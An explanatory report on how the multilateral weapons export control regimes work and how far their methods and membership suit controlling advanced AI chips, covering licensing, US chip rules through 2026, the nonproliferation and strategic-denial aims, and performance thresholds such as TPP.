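# Weapons-technology export control regimes as a means of controlling AI chips

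## How export control regimes work and where AI chips come from

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply these controls to arms and to dual-use items, which are civilian products that can also serve military or weapons purposes. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, works equally well in a pesticide plant and a nerve-gas plant. Four informal groups of supplier states, usually called export control regimes, coordinate these national controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The participating states agree on lists of sensitive items and guidelines for exporting them, which each state then implements through its own laws.

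Since October 2022 the United States has required export licenses for the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. A few companies in a few countries make nearly all of these chips. Nuclear and missile technology also had few suppliers when the regimes that control it began, so those regimes, or the methods they developed, might work for chips too. Whether they would depends partly on which countries belong to the regimes.

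### An imagined shipment

Suppose a firm in California sells 100 servers, each holding eight advanced AI chips, to a data-centre operator in Malaysia for delivery in December 2026.

The firm starts by classifying the goods. The US rules for dual-use exports, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), contain a control list whose technical entries describe the items that may need a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them, such as these servers, fall under 4A090. Classification depends on what the hardware can do, and the buyer's intentions are considered later.

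Next the firm looks up the destination, because the same entry can require a licence for one country but not another. The requirement for Malaysia changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced computing items to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. No licence is needed if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The imagined buyer is a Malaysian company, so the seller needs a licence.

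The seller must also ask who will use the servers and for what. A catch-all control requires a licence based on the end user or end use, and it can apply even to goods that appear on no list. The November rule contains a related end-use control. If the seller knows that the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, the sale needs a licence wherever the data centre is.

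The firm now applies to BIS, naming the goods, the quantity, the parties and the intended use. Officials assess, among other things, the risk of diversion, which is delivery to a user or place that the licence or the law does not allow. They decide applications for the five countries case by case. For these, according to the National Law Review, they also consider how well the destination's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. They can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions.

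After obtaining a licence, the exporter files an electronic declaration that gives the classification, value, consignee and licence number. Customs officers can compare the declaration with the licence, hold the cargo and open the crates. But they mostly check documents, and a server with controlled chips looks much like one without them. If the seller has described the goods falsely, the declaration may well look in order. Much of the system therefore depends on exporters classifying goods honestly and knowing their customers.

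If the operator in Malaysia later sells the servers to a buyer in a third country, that sale is a re-export and may require another licence under US law. The EAR can also apply to servers shipped from outside the United States, because the foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. According to the National Law Review, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR under this rule remains subject to them after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

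### Why supplier states coordinate

If BIS refuses the licence, the Malaysian operator may order from a company in another country. The American firm then loses the sale, and the refusal achieves nothing. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, Casey (2023) gives the two standing reasons for coordination: controls work better when buyers have no alternative source, and domestic exporters lose less business to foreign competitors.

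The Australia Group began as an effort to coordinate national controls on chemical exports. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with controls on certain chemicals, but these differed between countries, and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia therefore proposed a meeting of the countries concerned, and in June 1985 fifteen of them and the European Commission met in Brussels to align their export licensing.

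India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a state could turn technology supplied for peaceful purposes into a bomb. Supplier countries formed the NSG in response, according to Dawn's *What you need to know about the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The G7 countries founded the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the partners widened its scope to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Wassenaar began work in 1996, after the Cold War, and covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It is the regime most relevant to AI chips because its dual-use list is the one with categories for electronics and computers.

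| Regime | Founded | Occasion | Subject | Participants | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | India's nuclear test | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | Chemicals, biological agents and related equipment | 42 and the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Spread of nuclear-capable missiles | Missiles, drones and their components | 35 | Yes | No |
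| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | End of the Cold War and of CoCom | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | 42 | Yes | No |

The NSG has two dates because the group's own list has its first participants joining in 1974, while Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, put its formation in 1975. China has only one "yes", for the NSG. Bromley and Maletta write that after joining it, China applied to the other three regimes in the 2000s, but existing members still had concerns about its record on proliferation. The applications stalled and China lost interest.

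### Political commitments and national law

None of the four regimes is based on a treaty. The MTCR describes itself as an "informal political understanding" that creates no legally binding obligations, and it has no regime-wide arrangements for verifying compliance. When one partner doubts another's conduct, the two governments discuss it directly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group avoids the word "member" because it has no treaty. Wassenaar also has no formal means of enforcement, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

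A regime's list has no legal force in a country until the government writes it into national law. *Australia Group*, a WTO chapter by the group's secretariat, explains that national experts discuss a change to the list, participants approve it by consensus, and each participant then implements it under its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. The secretariat stresses that listing an item does not ban its export. Governments refuse a licence only where they see a particular concern that the item will end up in a weapons programme.

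The regimes have more influence than this arrangement suggests. The European Union bases its common dual-use controls on their lists, and Bromley and Maletta describe the lists as the main reference point for many states outside the regimes as well. Some binding international law also supports the weapons lists. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to act against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and illicit trade in related materials, but it puts no general duty on governments to control AI chips.

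### CoCom, the Cold War predecessor

Many writers call Wassenaar the successor of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet Union, its allies and China from 1950 until 1994. Casey accepts this description only in the sense that Wassenaar came after CoCom. Wassenaar did inherit CoCom's working method: no treaty, detailed lists, consensus on every change to them, and implementation through national law. But CoCom was otherwise a different kind of body. It had a named target, whereas Wassenaar's founding documents disclaim any intention to act against a state or group of states. CoCom never published its lists. Members also needed the unanimous consent of the others to sell certain highly controlled goods to a target country, so any one of them (there were at most 17) could block such a sale.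 Its partners noticed that the United States requested the most exceptions and also vetoed the most.

A Wassenaar state can approve the sale of a listed item on its own authority if it notifies the others. In today's regimes, one government can still veto a new entry on the control list, as Russia has done since 2022, but it cannot stop another government's sale. In 2000 a senior State Department official told the US Senate that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM".

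### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips that drew the images in video games. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units, were designed for neural networks from the start. The processor needs data quickly to make use of its speed, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit right beside it in the same package. A common type of server holds eight such packages, and a large data centre links tens of thousands or more.

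American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia is the leading designer, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. These companies own no factories for advanced chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC has begun advanced production in Arizona, but most of its leading-edge capacity is still in Taiwan. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then joins the processor and memory on a common base. Most of the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the third supplier is Micron in the United States.

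The foundries in turn depend on toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of the other equipment. China has companies at most of these stages, though they work without the newest foreign tools. Huawei, for example, designs AI chips, and the foundry SMIC makes them.

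Finished servers go to data centres, and the United States hosts more AI computing than any other country. Malaysia has become a large host in South-East Asia. Neighbouring Singapore is also a trading hub, where companies order and pay for hardware that they install elsewhere. The Gulf states are building data centres too. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that Washington licensed chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), apparently on condition that the buyers match their spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Location matters because a customer can use a chip without possessing it. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips have rented them in data centres abroad, including in South-East Asia, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

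### The chip countries and the regimes

The regimes' membership is public. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* and the MTCR's website name every government with its year of entry, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names all 42 participating states, and the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* does the same for the Australia Group. Set against the chip supply chain, the lists give this picture:

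| Country | Main part in the AI chip trade | NSG | Australia Group | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design, tools, hosting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Manufacture, packaging | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Tools, materials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
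| China | Restricted buyer, domestic producer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Trade, hosting | No | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | Hosting, transit | No | No | No | No |
| UAE | Hosting | No | No | No | No |

The four regimes cover the upstream end of the industry well, since every country that supplies the critical tools and memory takes part in all of them. They cover the downstream end poorly. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, belongs to none of them, and neither do the main transit and hosting countries outside the United States. Of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 as diversion risks, only Brazil takes part in any regime, and it belongs only to the NSG and the MTCR, which deal with nuclear goods and missiles.

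Taiwan is not in Wassenaar largely because most participating governments do not recognise it as a state, and admission requires consensus. Membership is in principle open to any state that produces or exports arms or dual-use goods and has effective export controls, and Taiwan would be among the strongest candidates on production alone.

A government can follow a regime's control list without being a member. The MTCR's partners encourage non-members to adopt their guidelines, Kazakhstan declared in 2015 that it would adhere to the Australia Group's, and Taiwan and Singapore already model their national control lists on those of the regimes. But non-members have no vote on what the lists contain and no regular place in the confidential exchanges about refused licences and suspect buyers. For chips, those exchanges would be most useful in the places where servers are bought and sold. Wassenaar's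 consensus rule worsens the mismatch between membership and the chip trade, because a new chip entry needs the agreement of Russia and of many states with hardly any part in that trade, while Taiwan has no say.

Even a perfect match of members would leave the content of the list to settle, and here the United States has not waited for the regimes. It has built its chip controls by amending its own regulations, starting with a rule that covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking items, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records. The main steps so far are these:

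- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its first rule on advanced AI chips and chipmaking, directed at China.
- 17 October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security reinforces it with two rules, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment.
- 4 April 2024: BIS publishes corrections to both, with the date recorded in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).
- 2 December 2024: two new foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory take effect, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
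- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement and three tiers of countries.
- 16 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds checks for foundries and packaging firms.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and sales plans largely stop, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*.
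- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports.
- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- Early 2026: the Commerce Department circulates a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule and withdraws it, Tom's Hardware reports.
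- 16 November 2026: BIS releases the remote access rule, which also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule; it takes effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

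## Choosing between nonproliferation and holding back a rival

A government can restrict chip exports to keep a dangerous capability away from anyone who might misuse it (nonproliferation) or to hold back the general technological progress of one rival state (strategic denial). Exporters may fill in the same licence form in either case, but the aims differ in who cannot buy, what other countries gain by helping, and what would count as success. Supplier states built today's export control regimes mainly for nonproliferation, so the aim largely determines how many of their rules and procedures a chip control can use.

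### What each aim asks of other countries

Nonproliferation is most fully developed in the nuclear trade. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises promise to pursue disarmament. Exporters may supply nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. A country that wants reactor fuel can therefore qualify for it by accepting these conditions.

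In principle, export controls set the same conditions for every buyer. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI distinguish these controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, from sanctions, which single out one state or end user and aim to change its behaviour. In practice, governments have always scrutinised some buyers more closely. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno write that most Wassenaar members implicitly wanted to concentrate on disruptive states such as North Korea and Iran. The Arrangement's founding document also provides for cooperation to keep sensitive goods from military users in a state whose behaviour causes serious concern, but that concern is about conduct, which a state can change.

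Success in nuclear nonproliferation is fairly easy to describe. It means that few states and no terrorist groups have the weapon. Most suppliers have a reason to help, because a new nuclear power or a stolen bomb would endanger them too. Even enemies have shared this interest. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while CoCom was restricting exports to it.

CoCom is the standard example of strategic denial. It restricted sales because of who the buyer was, and the Soviet Union could not earn general access by accepting inspections. Its members gained a shared military advantage over an opponent that directly threatened most of them.

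CoCom was meant to keep the West technologically ahead of the Soviet bloc, and historians still disagree about how much it helped. Lind and Mastanduno write that it clearly failed if the goal was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military peer, but they find mixed evidence on the more modest goal of preserving a lead. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A few years later, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who wrote a major study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing and spreading the foreign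 technology it did obtain, a weakness they argue China does not have.

America's allies also have less reason to help against China than they had against the Soviet Union. Those in Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade with China than the United States does, and less in the military competition, so their interests overlap less with Washington's. Even CoCom, whose members largely faced the same threat, had serious breaches. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and in 1987 US analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers.

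### How US policy combined the aims

Three weeks before BIS released its first rule on AI chips in October 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made an unusually open case for strategic denial. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he dropped the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also cited the restrictions on Russia earlier that year as proof that export controls could go beyond prevention to impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities.

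American law allows for both aims. The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the legal basis of the EAR, lists countering the spread of weapons of mass destruction, countering terrorism and preserving US military superiority together among its purposes. A separate paragraph makes leadership in science, technology and manufacturing a requirement of national security. That paragraph is partly a warning against overuse, since it requires officials to keep assessing whether controls damage the competitiveness that American leadership depends on.

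In practice the chip controls have moved towards broad denial, as Ball (2025) describes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's officials had promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few items. Chips still reached China through smuggling and loopholes, and in little more than two years the United States went from restricting a narrow range of products to the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule. The argument for the controls also changed. Leading supporters accepted that China could still develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, and said the controls were meant to deny it an AI ecosystem, the benefits of using AI throughout an economy.

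The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement covered so many countries largely because chips sold to them could end up in China or serve Chinese customers. Its worldwide scope makes it easy to mistake for a nonproliferation measure.

Since 2025 Washington has also used the controls as leverage in negotiations. According to SIPRI, the Biden administration often went beyond the regimes' lists but kept to national security objectives, while the Trump administration has maintained or expanded the controls on China and also used them in wider commercial negotiations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips with a 25 per cent tariff. It argues that both administrations treated chips as a geopolitical prize, and that frequent changes make planning hard for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

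Nonproliferation also involves bargains. Under the NPT, for example, the buyer offers inspections and a promise of restraint, which make the sale less dangerous. Tariff revenue does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. An ally that gives up sales to China also has to wonder whether Washington will soon allow American firms to make them. The 2018 act does not list trade concessions among its purposes, although its reference to carrying out US foreign policy is broad enough to cover many aims.

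### The uranium analogy and the Secure Chips Agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a nonproliferation case for chip controls, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both take great resources and complex industrial processes to produce. The amount of fissile material affects a weapon's yield, and the amount of computing power affects what an AI model can do. The paper cites analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used and models' scores on standard benchmarks. Officials can also count and locate chips, unlike algorithms, because chips are physical objects. Under the proposal, sellers would apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Inspectors would compare the chips' actual locations with declared inventories and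 verify that chips declared obsolete had gone out of use.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They would restrain China by deterrence instead. They argue that a great power that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect rivals to sabotage its data centres, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. On chip security, they see China as a possible partner. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its weapons materials through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because loose uranium threatened both countries. If Washington treated chips like fissile material, they suggest, Beijing might do the same. Yet their own example of chip smuggling is a shipment from Singapore to China, so even here the aim of nonproliferation overlaps with that of holding back a rival.

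In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adds the other half of the nuclear bargain, access in return for restraint. Belfield imagines an International AI Agency that would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Under a linked treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that met those safeguards. A country that failed to meet them could change its practices and apply again.

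The agreement would need few signatories to work. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three, nearly all in the United States and allied territories. A buyer could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips soon outperform old ones. The agreement would not restrict most of the chip industry. Belfield and colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

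Belfield expects suppliers to join partly out of self-interest. Once they regulate AI developers at home, they will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that attracts business by having no rules. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, but notes that existing controls already do. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a division between countries that may buy and countries that may not, much as some states resent the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

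China is the hardest case for the proposal. Belfield argues that giving China conditional access to chips would be less antagonistic than the near-total cut-off in force when he wrote. But he also thinks the agency would more likely begin among US allies, without China. If China could not join, it could not gain access by meeting the safeguards, and the agreement would function as strategic denial against it.

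### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as approximately the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Nobody can give an equivalent number of chips. Several governments have used the computing power of a training run as a proxy for risk, with 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a common threshold. But Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year, so the amount of hardware needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast.

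Advanced chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Banks, hospitals, universities and internet companies all use AI chips, often through rented servers, whereas weapons-grade uranium has very few civilian buyers. Belfield also cites a projection that a single training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) observes that nonproliferation models are often impractical when commercial sales bring wider social benefits. Belfield's figure of one chip in 400,000 shows that most chips could stay outside the agreement, but the few inside it would still have many legitimate buyers.

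China, the main target of the chip controls, already has what nonproliferation would try to keep from it. It is one of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. It also designs and manufactures AI chips, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built highly competitive models. Export controls may still affect the size of a lead over China by changing how many advanced chips it has and when it gets them.

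China has also made no promise that the controls could enforce. Nearly all states have accepted treaty limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no treaty bars governments from training large AI models, spreading them through their economies or using them in their armed forces. The United States does all three. Belfield's safeguards would fill part of this gap by giving suppliers a common standard to apply to buyers, but governments would first have to agree on them.

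The analogy fits terrorists and pariah states much better, since the great powers have a common interest in keeping dangerous AI from them. But a terrorist group may need too few chips for chip controls to stop it, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the public release of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower if the model could help make weapons of mass destruction. Their strategy also includes controls on model weights and on access to AI systems, since a group that can download such a model has little need to smuggle a data centre's worth of chips.

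### Legitimacy and retaliation

Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI argued in June 2026 that chip controls may damage the regimes they borrow from if those controls are mainly strategic denial. The regimes' controls are neutral between countries and rest on shared security concerns, so controls aimed at particular states, or at purely strategic advantage, could weaken the legitimacy of the whole system. Governments that impose controls suddenly or trade them for concessions lose their partners' trust. Acting outside the regimes also bypasses the technical assessments and information exchanges that participants developed over decades. Bromley and Maletta also see signs of American withdrawal, such as the Commerce Department reportedly restricting staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

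They warn that other governments will copy the practice, and much of their evidence comes from China. Since 2023 Beijing has extended its export controls to critical minerals and the technology for processing them, on which many foreign manufacturers depend. It used these controls to respond first to US restrictions on technology and later to higher US tariffs. It then used export controls against Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan. It also restricted sales to certain European companies. Beijing presented the European measures as a response to arms sales to Taiwan, but it announced them one day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia's military industry. Through the mineral controls, Beijing has also learned in much more detail which foreign companies rely on Chinese supplies.

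China says its controls protect national security and national interests and fulfil its nonproliferation obligations. A Chinese white paper on arms control, published at the end of 2025, stresses China's active part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, its contacts with the other regimes and its efforts to improve its own system. SIPRI welcomes this but notes that Beijing has not publicly acknowledged how far its controls now depart from the regimes' lists. Bromley and Maletta suggest that the regimes might review China's old membership applications, though they admit this would be very difficult at present.

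Defenders of the US controls can reply that keeping military technology from a likely opponent is a normal part of security policy. Bromley and Maletta accept states' right to decide the content of their own controls. The 2018 US act on export controls states that controls are most effective when they are multilateral, but it allows unilateral ones to protect specific security and foreign policy interests. The reply also has some historical support. CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group coexisted for almost twenty years, and strategic denial did not destroy nuclear cooperation in that period, perhaps because governments kept the two in separate bodies with separate purposes.

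The reply is strongest for chips that would help the Chinese armed forces. It is weaker for slowing the whole Chinese economy, and it does not support selling exemptions for trade concessions. SIPRI's warning concerns a risk more than a measured harm. China has retaliated, but partly in response to tariffs and the dispute over Taiwan. The most serious obstruction inside the regimes is still Russia's veto on new list entries.

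### Which regime tools fit each aim

Strategic denial can still use several of the regimes' methods, though often with a smaller group of countries.

| Regime tool | For nonproliferation | For denial of a peer rival |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control list | Thresholds follow the danger | Thresholds follow the rival's progress |
| Decision by consensus | Slow, but gives rules wide acceptance | Unworkable if the target or its partners have a vote |
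| Notices of refused licences | Useful among all suppliers | Useful among governments that support the denial |
| Promise of peaceful use | Can justify a sale if inspectors can check it | Carries little weight if civilian progress is also a concern |
| Checks after delivery | Mostly in the buyer's country | Mostly in third countries that might divert goods |

When the aim of export controls shifts from nonproliferation to holding back a rival, the promise of peaceful use loses the most value. Under its founding document, the Wassenaar Arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions". Under a nonproliferation policy, a hospital that can show it will use the chips to analyse scans has gone a long way towards justifying the sale. If the aim is to deny China an AI ecosystem, a hospital in Shanghai is part of the economy that the controls target, so proof of peaceful use does not help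 its case.

The United States is not trying to hold back third countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, so it can offer them chips in return for good export controls, accurate records and inspections, an exchange like the one in the NPT. The licensing criteria that BIS set for Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026 include an element of this exchange. Although it resembles nonproliferation, the exchange serves to deny chips to China. It also depends on buyers wanting American chips enough to accept the conditions. Ball thinks that China will inevitably develop an alternative computing ecosystem, and that every additional control gives it a stronger reason to do so.

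## Defining which chips need a licence

Exporters need a description of the listed goods that is precise enough to apply to their own products. Regime experts usually choose a technical parameter, such as power, strength or speed, and set a threshold for it. They then exclude products of little concern and add notes that define the terms. Choosing the parameter has been the hard part for AI chips, because a manufacturer can quickly redesign a chip to avoid the threshold for whichever parameter is chosen.

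### How regimes write a list entry

Control lists usually set a threshold on a technical parameter, as they do for industrial lasers. In the EU's list, which mostly follows the regimes' lists, the parameter for certain infrared lasers is output power. The November 2026 update raised the general threshold for single-mode models from 1 to 2 kilowatts (National Law Review, 2026). Industrial multimode lasers with low beam quality are exempt up to 40 kilowatts. A new note elsewhere in the list exempts certain optical-fibre components designed to sense temperatures between −100 and 150 °C.

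Regimes can loosen or tighten thresholds. In the same update, the limit for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, which frees many products from licensing. The Australia Group tightened its entry for machines that build DNA and RNA by lowering the threshold from chains longer than 1,500 bases to chains longer than 500.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can describe some goods by their purpose. Its list of nuclear items covers equipment "especially designed or prepared", in the NPT's words, for work such as enriching uranium. This works well for a centrifuge rotor built for enrichment, which has practically no other use. For dual-use goods, the group relies on numerical thresholds. Maraging steel, for example, is used in industrial tooling as well as centrifuges, and the group lists it only if its tensile strength is at least 1,950 megapascals.

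AI chips are more like steel than centrifuge rotors, because their construction doesn't reveal their use. The same processor can help design a missile or recommend products to online shoppers. Chip entries come closest to stating a purpose with the phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", which separates server chips from gaming cards but not military users from civilian ones. The entries therefore have to rely mostly on numerical thresholds, which go out of date much faster for computers than for steel.

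### Older measures of computer performance

In the 1990s CoCom and then Wassenaar rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For each processing unit, the exporter multiplied the calculation rate R by a factor for word length WL, the number of bits in each number:

Theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation counted as half. The exporter then added up the performance of the units, giving less weight to those after the first.

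Ordinary computers soon reached speeds once found only in supercomputers. In the mid-1990s an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a military user in a country such as China or Russia. By early 2002 the US government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. Apple used the export limit to advertise its Power Mac G4 desktop computer in 1999, presenting it as something the US government classed as a weapon.

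In 2006 the United States adopted a new Wassenaar measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second, and weights them by type of processor:

APP = the sum of W × R over all processors, where W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others

The weights helped to distinguish purpose-built supercomputers, which often used vector processors, from cabinets full of ordinary servers. But governments still had to raise the threshold, from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 today. They raised these limits because it made little sense to license goods that companies sold by the million, and because a buyer could connect many small computers to do the work of a large one. The old levels had not become harmless, since a computer that could help simulate a nuclear explosion in 1996 could still do so in 2002.

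APP also doesn't measure most of what makes a chip useful for AI. Neural networks work well with short, imprecise numbers, so AI chips devote most of their circuitry to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP below 18 even at the higher weight. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

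### Total processing performance and performance density

The US entry 3A090 uses a measure that suits this kind of arithmetic, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and addition separately. Manufacturers count the same way in their data sheets, so an exporter can multiply the advertised rate by the bit length. The exporter uses the highest result among the number formats that the chip supports. Some manufacturers also list a doubled rate for calculations that skip zeros, but the exporter does not use that rate.

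Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which puts different formats on one scale. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

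A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and a chip package may hold several. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised type that manufacturers adopted at about the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. Without a density limit, a designer could sell smaller chips that each stayed below the TPP threshold and leave the buyer to connect them. Halving an A100 would reduce its TPP to 2,496 but would not change its density, because its area would also halve.

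BIS set the present US limits in October 2023. The EU set its first threshold in 2025 and a second in November 2026, though the regimes had not agreed on either by consensus.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| US 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| US 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| US 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
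| US 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| EU, 2025 | 6,000 or more | Any |
| EU, 2026, data-centre chips only | 1,600 to below 6,000 | 5.92 or more |

A US entry covers any chip that meets either of its tests. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside both entries if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exempts most gaming hardware, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, is too fast to qualify. Nvidia released a slower version, the 4090 D, for China.

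Nvidia's published figures are enough to classify its best-known data-centre chips:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | Die area, mm² | TPP | Performance density | US entry | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a | Since 2026 |
| H100 | 989 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a | Since 2025 |
| H20 | 148 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | None | No |

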